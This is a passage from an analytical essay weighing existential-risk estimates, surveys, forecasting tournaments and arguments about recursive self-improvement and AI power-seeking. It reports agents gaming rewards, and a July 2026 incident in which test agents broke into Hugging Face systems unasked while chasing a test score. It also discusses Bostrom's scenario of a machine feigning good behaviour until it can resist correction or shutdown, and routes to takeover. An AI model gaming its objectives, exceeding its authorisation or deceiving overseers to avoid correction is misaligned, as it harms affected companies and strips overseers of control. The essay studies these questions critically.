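Ord had written that a war between great powers in the 2020s seemed "almost unthinkable". Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers much closer to one. Ord expected arsenals to grow again, with the last big treaty between the United States and Russia due to expire in 2026. Larger arsenals would matter for his estimate of the risk from nuclear war, which he had kept low partly because nobody knew of a way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction.

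Covid gave him reasons to be both less and more worried about pandemics. Scientists produced several vaccines within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. But Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and researchers went on making pathogens more dangerous to study them.

The AI estimate is the odd one because it stayed the same while the main mechanism behind it changed. *The Precipice* had focused on systems trained to pursue a goal against opposition, like the ones that beat champions at board games. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which Ord said are not inherently agents, so the scenario in his book "doesn't directly apply". He called this "a big deal", though he expected people to build agents out of language models. He also thought that competition between companies had increased the risk and that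 new interest from governments had reduced it.

That can be reasonable if the changes roughly cancel, but no one else can check whether they do. Only Ord can say what would change his estimate of one in ten, whereas anyone can recalculate the risk of an asteroid impact when astronomers find more asteroids.

### Asking AI researchers

Grace's group, AI Impacts, has repeated its survey several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 edition, which drew responses from 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, about 15% of those invited. Randomly chosen groups answered different versions of the question about extinction.

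| What AI might cause | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI by any means. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the danger easier to picture. The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures.

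Wording had an even larger effect on dates. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

The low response rate adds to the doubt. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, they make up only 7.5% of the people AI Impacts invited. The people who didn't respond may have similar views, or may have ignored the survey because they found the subject silly.

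Survey answers also go out of date. AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but researchers had answered it in December 2024. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, much sooner than most forecasters had expected.

These surveys still show that many people who build AI, and not only philosophers at Oxford, are concerned about extinction. But we can't use them to determine whether the risk is nearer to 1% or 20%.

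### Ten ways to get a number

In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (2013), Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel wrote that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk used a rigorous method. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020). They found that 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They also informally rated ten methods for quantifying these risks.

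| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High |
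| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Surveys that give better forecasters more weight | Low to medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which uses no evidence about any particular danger. If we live at an ordinary moment in human history, there is a 97.5% chance that we aren't in the last 2.5% of it. So if humanity is 200,000 years old, it will probably last at least another 5,100 years. Another version gives a 20% chance that we won't survive the next century. The estimate depends on the version and on assumptions about how long history is and how the risk is spread over it.

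Simple models estimate the probability of a disaster by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, the steps might be that a worker catches the virus and that the safety measures then fail to contain it. These models are less objective than they look. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and his colleague Thomas Inglesby got a result more than ten million times higher than the virologist Ron Fouchier got from the same model. Fouchier's own laboratory had made an altered bird-flu virus.

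Extrapolating from past events is unreliable when the events are rare. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.4% per year, a century of records has about a two-in-three chance of containing no such impact, so a researcher who relied on those records would probably underestimate the danger. Counting near misses can help. A fault tree maps how smaller failures could combine into a large one, so that people can see where to intervene. Bayesian networks do the same and can also handle failures that depend on each other, but nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly.

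Multiplying survey medians can also produce a number that doesn't match what the group believes. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that superintelligence arrives and the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Their answers are 90% and 5%, 10% and 50%, and 50% and 1%. The medians are 50% and 5%, which multiply to 2.5%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 4.5%, 5% and 0.5%, with a median of 4.5%.

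Beard and colleagues also describe a problem close to the charge about prestige. The media and policymakers often welcome a single person's estimate, particularly when they can link it to a famous academic, and people seem to accept one known person's judgement more easily than a collective one. They also say that concern for reputation discourages good practice among researchers, who risk looking less credible if they state their uncertainty and risk someone finding a mistake if they set out their reasoning.

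Baum argued in a reply, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (2020), that a probability means little until we know how severe the event is. "Nuclear war" could mean one bomb or thousands, and the chance of the first is much higher. He also thought better analyses would require large investments. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, he pointed out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so we can't use past events to estimate how often to expect them. Beard and colleagues accepted in *Existential Risk Assessment* that the more rigorous methods are harder to use, but thought the field could easily improve on both counts, for example by writing down its assumptions, which takes almost no effort.

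### Following one figure home

Thorstad's blog series *Exaggerating the Risks* traces published estimates back to their sources. One of its cases is Millett and Snyder-Beattie's paper on biological threats, which gives three ranges for the extinction risk, together spanning 0.00016% to 2% per century.

The 2% at the top matches the median answer in an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. Participants estimated how likely an engineered pandemic was to wipe out humanity by 2100. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote up the results, said readers should take them with "a grain of salt" because biases had probably affected the answers. People who attend a conference about global catastrophes may also worry about them more than other experts do.

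The lowest range comes from a simple model based on an estimate that American research on dangerous viruses has a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic by accident. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would kill everyone. This gives a 0.00016% to 0.008% chance of human extinction over a century.

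No data supports the figure of one in 10,000, because no pandemic has ever come close to killing everyone. If the true figure were one in 100, both ends of the range would be a hundred times higher.

The middle range extends a pattern in the deaths from past wars and terrorist attacks, in which events become rarer at a steady rate as they become deadlier. This method works only if the pattern continues far beyond any event on record, all the way to human extinction. The pattern might not continue that far, because a pathogen would have to reach remote islands and research stations, whose inhabitants could learn of it before it arrived.

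Ord's one in 30 is higher than all three ranges, although it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. The largest published figure of the three is closest to his and has the weakest source. Millett and Snyder-Beattie presented the ranges side by side, so an attentive reader can see how far apart they are. The danger is that someone may later quote the 2% alone and cite the journal article instead of the conference survey.

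Thorstad's title claims more than the tracing can prove. The tracing shows that the high estimate has little support, but the true probability could still be higher than the estimate.

### A tournament about the end of the world

One way to improve on separate opinions is to have people with different views argue. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tried this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events over the short term, usually up to two years ahead.

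Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read the arguments of another team. Because the institute couldn't wait until 2100 to check the forecasts, it paid participants for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

In these forecasts, a catastrophe was the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 9%. The table compares their forecasts of extinction with Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe, a broader category.

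| Cause | Ord | Experts, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from nuclear war is close to the superforecasters' estimate, but his estimate for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times higher than theirs. His figures include collapse and dystopia, which explains part of the difference but hardly all of it.

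Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that four months of discussion didn't materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, particularly when nobody will be able to embarrass them with the result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

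About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have arrived with the movement's views. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that experts willing to spend months discussing extinction with strangers are unusually open to odd ideas.

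The superforecasters weren't entirely consistent either. When asked directly, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would be producing explosive economic growth by 2070. When the institute put the superforecasters' own predictions about computing costs and spending into a published model, the result was about 35%. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but the difference shows how much a forecast can depend on the method used to make it.

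The institute also found that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected this to affect experts and superforecasters less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. The commenter who raised the point replied that even a much smaller effect would change the estimates enormously.

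In 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it. After eight weeks of discussion, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it at 20%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, but not all skilled forecasters are sceptical. Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe happened first.

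### Checking the early answers

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and superforecasters 9.7%. In 2026 the institute reported that forecasters were still underestimating AI progress.

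The experts' record does not show that they were right about extinction. Both groups had also erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.6 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the typical individual in either group was less accurate than a simple assumption that current trends would continue.

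Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their beliefs about long-term risk, so their records give us little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

This will probably remain true for a long time. Forecasts of AI test scores test how well someone judges the speed of progress, but a person can judge that correctly and still be wrong about whether powerful AI would kill everyone. Faster progress does undermine one reason for low estimates, that such AI probably wouldn't arrive this century. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction when the institute asked them to suppose that powerful AI would arrive by 2070. But four times 0.38% is only about 1.5%, well below Ord's figure.

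Scoring is also nearly useless for rare events. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one person gives extinction a 3% chance, another gives it 0.38%, and humanity survives, their penalties are 0.0009 and 0.00001, so both look like excellent forecasters. Nobody would be left to calculate the scores after an extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned that forecasting tournaments suit this subject poorly, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

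More of the questions will have answers in 2030. Those answers should show whether people who forecast well over eight years agree about extinction, but eight years is a small part of a century.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that these problems are so serious that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does, or by using a well-tested theory, as an astronomer does for an asteroid, but that neither is available for extinction from AI. Forecasts of it therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing that judgement as a percentage makes it look more precise without adding evidence.

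They also point out that we can't identify people who are good at estimating this kind of risk, because someone who always exaggerates the chance of very rare events will hardly ever be caught. Their political objection is that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and "a forecaster feels that the risk is 10%" isn't such a reason. They prefer policies that are worth having whether the risk is large or negligible.

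The usual reply is that decisions about catastrophic risk imply a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans. At $7 million per life, that is a loss of about $240 trillion. A government that rejects a $1 billion programme that would halve the risk, solely because of its cost, is acting as if the chance of the catastrophe were below about one in 120,000.

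This reply is correct, but the decision implies only that the probability is above or below some threshold, not what that threshold is. A government can also have reasons other than cost, such as doubt that the programme would work.

The missing number matters more when a policy costs more. The $1 billion programme passes if the risk is close to any of the tournament's estimates, so the government doesn't need to decide who is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support it if it had other benefits. If the only way to halve the risk were to stop developing advanced AI, at a cost of $10 trillion, the threshold would rise to about 8%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe on this scale at about 2%, while Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover at 25%. The government would have to choose between these estimates, and it could not use forecasting records or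 surveys to do so.

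## The premises about advanced AI

AI accounts for more than half of the existential risk in Ord's estimates, and critics often treat it as the clearest case of speculation. But the argument about AI is a chain of claims, and some have much more evidence behind them than others. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom needs roughly these five:

1. Machines can match and then exceed people at most intellectual tasks.
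2. They may improve very quickly once they do AI research themselves.
3. They may pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
4. People may be unable to stop or correct them.
5. Humanity may permanently lose control of its future as a result.

Later writers have tried to make the argument with fewer premises. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a version that doesn't require rapid self-improvement by AI. He argues that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He also argues that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power over humans until humanity has none left.

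### Matching people at most tasks

Bostrom supported the first claim partly by describing several routes to a machine as capable as a person, so that the failure of one wouldn't rule out such a machine. Programmers might work out how to write the software for it, or scientists might scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus, and later Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, denied that machines would match human ability any time soon. In 2014 neither side could test much, because the AI systems of the day did one narrow job each.

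METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their ability by the length of the tasks they can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026.

A system with a 16-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, and most of METR's tasks involve software, where answers are fairly easy to check. METR also considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, the first claim now has partial evidence. It is still conjecture that machines will also outdo people at most other work, including work with no clear test of success.

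### Machines that improve machines

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the second claim its classic form in 1965. A machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham (2026) quotes him in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Bostrom expressed the idea as an equation:

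rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Once a system does its own design work, doubling its intelligence doubles the effort. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom also supposes that recalcitrance might fall in inverse proportion to intelligence. Doubling the intelligence then makes growth four times as fast, and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

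In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) reviews Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that AI systems would be easy to improve. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but modest. Engineers could quickly tidy up the first simulated brain, run a system on better hardware, or have it read the whole Library of Congress, but access to that library has not made humans superintelligent. Thorstad argues that other reasons, such as the suggestion that a single clever software insight might be enough, only restate the hope that improvement will be easy.

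Bostrom's historical evidence is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. He supposes that computer systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the research effort needed for each doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Computers' intelligence also didn't keep pace with their hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

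Chalmers's argument depends on a similar assumption, that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent designs. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), which defends the possibility of a singularity, also points out that his proof assumes this. Chalmers gives the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater ability led to the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one case from the first days of computing, when many discoveries were still easy to make, and that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

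Thorstad then gives his own reasons to expect the process to slow down:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- **One slow step can hold up the rest.** If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the remainder, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast.
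- **Hardware has physical limits.** New chips need mines, factories and electricity, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Performance lags behind computing power.** Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and weather forecasting.

Some of these objections are older. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gave an example of the first in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). If each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the one before, the system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start.

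Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". The published version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend.

### Whether diminishing returns are enough

Harder problems don't necessarily slow progress, because the number of researchers can grow too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers improvements in software alone, which don't have to wait for new factories. If each improvement doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, progress speeds up unless the next doubling takes at least twice as much work as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

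| Increase in work from one doubling to the next | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | about 2 days | 2.3 years |
| 50% | about 27 days | 3.8 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 10 years |
| 200% | about 38 years | about 113 years |

The 14% comes from Thorstad's own figure for chips, since an 18-fold rise over about 21 doublings is roughly 14% per doubling. The history he cites as evidence of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion, provided each doubling also doubles the useful research effort.

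That condition may well fail. If twice as many researchers get only 1.4 times as much done, because they must wait for each other's results or for experiments to finish, the second row slows down instead of speeding up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Philip Trammell, who argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research.

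The argument about slow steps is also weaker than it looks. A limit of ten times the present pace would rule out infinite growth but still allow a decade of progress in a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that a true singularity, with infinite capability at a fixed date, would require the gains from successive generations of AI to add up to infinity while the times between generations add up to a finite total. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years. If every generation takes a month, there is no singularity, however large the gains. There is also none if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, because the sum of those times grows without limit.

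Training a large model takes time, so the gaps between generations probably can't shrink to zero. But a society could lose control of a machine long before its intelligence became infinite. Thorstad's case against Bostrom's curve is therefore stronger than his case against a few years of very fast progress.

Thorstad's point about performance depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should outscore them by about ten to one, so steady gains in rating mean exponential gains in those odds. Thorstad invited defenders to name a measure of ability that has grown exponentially, and wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible one. METR's time horizon, introduced the following year, is a candidate. But AI companies were also spending rapidly growing sums on computing power during those years, so the trend doesn't show that AI was driving its own progress.

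### What the companies' figures show

By 2026 the idea had spread well beyond philosophy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes the heads of Meta and Anthropic on it. In September 2026 Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which is on the website of GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

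Chan and his co-authors report that in August Anthropic's systems completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. Chan and his co-authors add that AI systems can be copied, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now do this work. They think the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, but they call the evidence "preliminary". InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, says they also accept that these obstacles, or a shortage of computing hardware, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

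Thorstad's argument about slow steps also applies to the 26%. If that share of the work took no time and the rest went on as before, Anthropic would move about 1.35 times as fast. To double its pace, half the work would have to take no time. This estimate is crude, because AI also helps with the other 74% and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. But it fits with the company's September 2026 system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, which reports no sustained doubling of Anthropic's research pace due to AI.

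The most careful economic treatment is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists. They model how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be for acceleration to sustain itself. In a note on the paper published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that the most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A lack of data, computing power or experiments might stall an acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their numerical estimates "very loose".

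That is far from both Good's "unquestionably" and Thorstad's 2024 remark that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". Self-sustaining acceleration is still a conjecture. People who say that self-improvement has already begun may mean any case in which AI helps to build AI, while others reserve the term for growth that speeds up by itself or needs no humans. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split between observers who take the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming and those who see ordinary software tools.

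The claim that each new generation of AI models shortens the wait for the next can at least be tested before any catastrophe. Chan and his co-authors want governments to place auditors inside AI companies and make the companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast AI is progressing. A few years of such reports would show whether the claim is true.

### From useful power to a takeover

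Bostrom supports the third claim with two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The second, instrumental convergence, is that certain means help with nearly every goal. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of selling shoes could both use more money and more computers, and being switched off would hinder both. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds self-improvement to the list of useful means, which connects this claim to the previous one.

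Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three different claims here:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument depends on the third. Very few people who want money also want to rule the world. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

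This is a gap in Bostrom's reasoning, but Thorstad asks for more than Carlsmith's version needs. Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans, not that a wide range of intelligent agents will. If companies run millions of agents, even a rare tendency to seek power could matter. But Carlsmith then has to explain why all the other agents, and the people using them, wouldn't stop the few dangerous ones.

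Defenders usually base the third claim on misalignment, a mismatch between a system's goals and what people want. There are many small examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another agent was trained to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it kept collecting them and ignored the chests.

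Thorstad accepts that such things happen but doubts that they scale up. A machine that cared slightly too much about green tea would also be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The examples come from simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows that the model could tell right from wrong when asked, but not how a more capable system would behave during days of unsupervised work.

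### Trying to prove it

Other researchers have tried to show mathematically that most agents would seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent can expect to do from its present situation, averaged over the rewards it might care about:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the value of the best plan starting from situation s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which is subtracted because power concerns only the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E denotes the average. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that under most ways of assigning the rewards, a situation with more options gives at least as much power as one with fewer, and that it is usually best to keep options open.

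A small example shows how the proof works. An agent can either shut down or enter a room with three places where it could settle, and it cares only about where it ends up. If each of the four outcomes has a different, randomly assigned reward, shutting down has the best reward in only a quarter of cases, so three-quarters of the possible agents will avoid it.

Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, nine harmless places where the agent can count sheep but from which it can never return. The best reward now falls in Dreamland three-quarters of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. Designers could then make agents safe by giving them a Dreamland. If a clever agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as nearly the same thing, as someone might object, then we can't predict what an agent will do by counting its options,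 and the conclusion about shutdown fails too.

He also objects that Turner's model leaves out training, though agents don't get their values at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he came close to becoming one, because his upbringing favoured the values he has. A machine's training would likewise favour some values over others.

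In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes similar objections to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their model divides the universe into regions and shows that a superintelligent agent will take resources from a region it cares little about whenever it can gain more by using them elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to how he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. If the agent cared a lot about humanity's region, the same theorem would imply that it brings resources to us. He calls it "a simple matter" for designers to arrange this.

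That argument is too hasty. In the model, a designer can set the agent's concern for humanity to any number, but developers can't do this with a language model. They have to produce the concern through training, and the two sides dispute whether they can do so reliably. Thorstad's better point is that the theorem can't settle that dispute.

He also complains that writers describe these agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple-minded to take in a reason not to. The complaint holds against the models, which leave such reasons out. It is weaker against Bostrom's first thesis, because a person can understand why fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

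Some defenders concede part of this. In a forum discussion, Elstner agreed that Turner's theorems don't prove that any particular agent will probably seek power, but pointed to later work by Victoria Krakovna that comes closer to showing this. In 2023, she and János Kramár argued that power-seeking can be probable in trained agents. Their argument addresses one of Thorstad's complaints, that the theorems ignore training, but it concerns agents that avoid being switched off, which is much less than taking over the world.

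### Agents that broke out of a test

An accident in July 2026 provided better evidence about trained systems. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. OpenAI and METR published reports on the incident in August. METR found that hundreds of agents had taken part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

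This is partial evidence for the modest form of the third claim, since capable systems did something serious that their makers had neither intended nor authorised. It also weakens Thorstad's appeal to GPT-4o, because most of these agents could presumably have explained why breaking into a company's computers is wrong.

The incident doesn't support the claim that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. Agents pursuing a test score are more like the agent that hoarded keys than like one seeking power over people. They were also being tested on hacking, so they might behave differently on other work, such as bookkeeping.

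### Losing control for good

Bostrom supports the fourth claim by arguing that a capable machine would have reasons to resist correction. If it could foresee that people would change its goals or switch it off, it might behave well until it was strong enough to stop them.

The July incident provides only weak evidence for this. About a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already made it public, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. People had failed to keep watch, which is worrying, but they could still intervene. Chan and his co-authors fear that humans may have little or no oversight of AI research once AI does most of it. That would make such delays longer and more dangerous, but it is a prediction about systems that companies haven't built yet.

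Bostrom's case for permanence depends on how fast AI improves. If one project's machine goes from human level to far beyond it in days or months, nobody else has time to catch up, and that machine can gain unrivaled power. The economist Robin Hanson, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, had already disputed such a sudden, local takeover in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

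Thorstad says in his paper on the singularity that, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities, defenders must also explain three things: how one system could get ahead of rivals that have time to respond, how a less powerful machine could overpower humanity, and why we should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. The need to act now looks easier to explain than it did in 2024 because systems have improved so quickly, but the other two are as hard to explain as before.

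Carlsmith's machines would rely on more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money, persuading people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall short of an existential catastrophe, so it isn't enough to show that a machine could cause a financial crisis or launch some missiles. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a hostile machine, unlike an exploded warhead, could keep acting against the survivors. That scenario still needs an account of how the machine would keep its power stations running and its chips supplied.

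No evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows that a loss of control over AI would be permanent. Researchers can count temporary losses of control, as astronomers count small asteroid impacts, but they don't know how that count relates to the chance of a permanent one. Asteroids of every size obey the same law of gravity, but a machine that could keep control permanently would have abilities that today's agents lack.

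### What hindsight can't show

Later evidence doesn't show that people who were confident in 2014 had good reason to be. Bostrom thought it highly likely that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within years at most, and perhaps within minutes. He drew historical support for this from a misreading of Moore's law, which would remain a misreading even if AI research suddenly sped up. The agents in the July incident were built on language models, which learn from human writing, not simulated brains. Thorstad is right that Bostrom's appeals to simulated brains and sudden insights gave little reason to expect rapid progress by any route.

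Critics should also be judged by what was known when they wrote. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) that "the mere possibility of recursively self-improving software remains unproven". That was a fair statement then, even if someone later proves that such software is possible. Thorstad's request for a measure of ability that grows exponentially was also fair when he made it.

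In 2014, Bostrom had an argument that machines might become very capable and might have goals that differ from ours. That was enough to justify studying the problem, but not to justify confidence that a superintelligence would arrive suddenly and take permanent control.

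## When academic standing is evidence

Few readers can check Turner's theorems or the economics of self-improving software themselves. Most have to decide whom to believe, and they rely partly on a university's name.

It is often reasonable to trust a claim because of the academic standing of the person making it. Someone has epistemic authority if their standing gives other people a reason to believe their claims without checking the argument. A cardiologist has this authority on questions about the heart. Her patient can reasonably take the pills she prescribes, because her training makes her far more likely to be right than he would be after an evening of reading. Her authority doesn't extend to subjects outside her training, such as interest rates.

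In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi asks why we should assume that an expert's judgement is evidence at all. We can trust astronomers about eclipses because their predictions keep coming true, but experts on human extinction have no such record, so a reader needs some other reason to trust them.

### Five tests for an expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a layperson who has to choose between two supposed experts who disagree, and who has no time to become an expert herself. He thinks she can look at five kinds of evidence:

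- the arguments that each expert gives
- whether other experts agree
- appraisals by third parties, including degrees and academic posts
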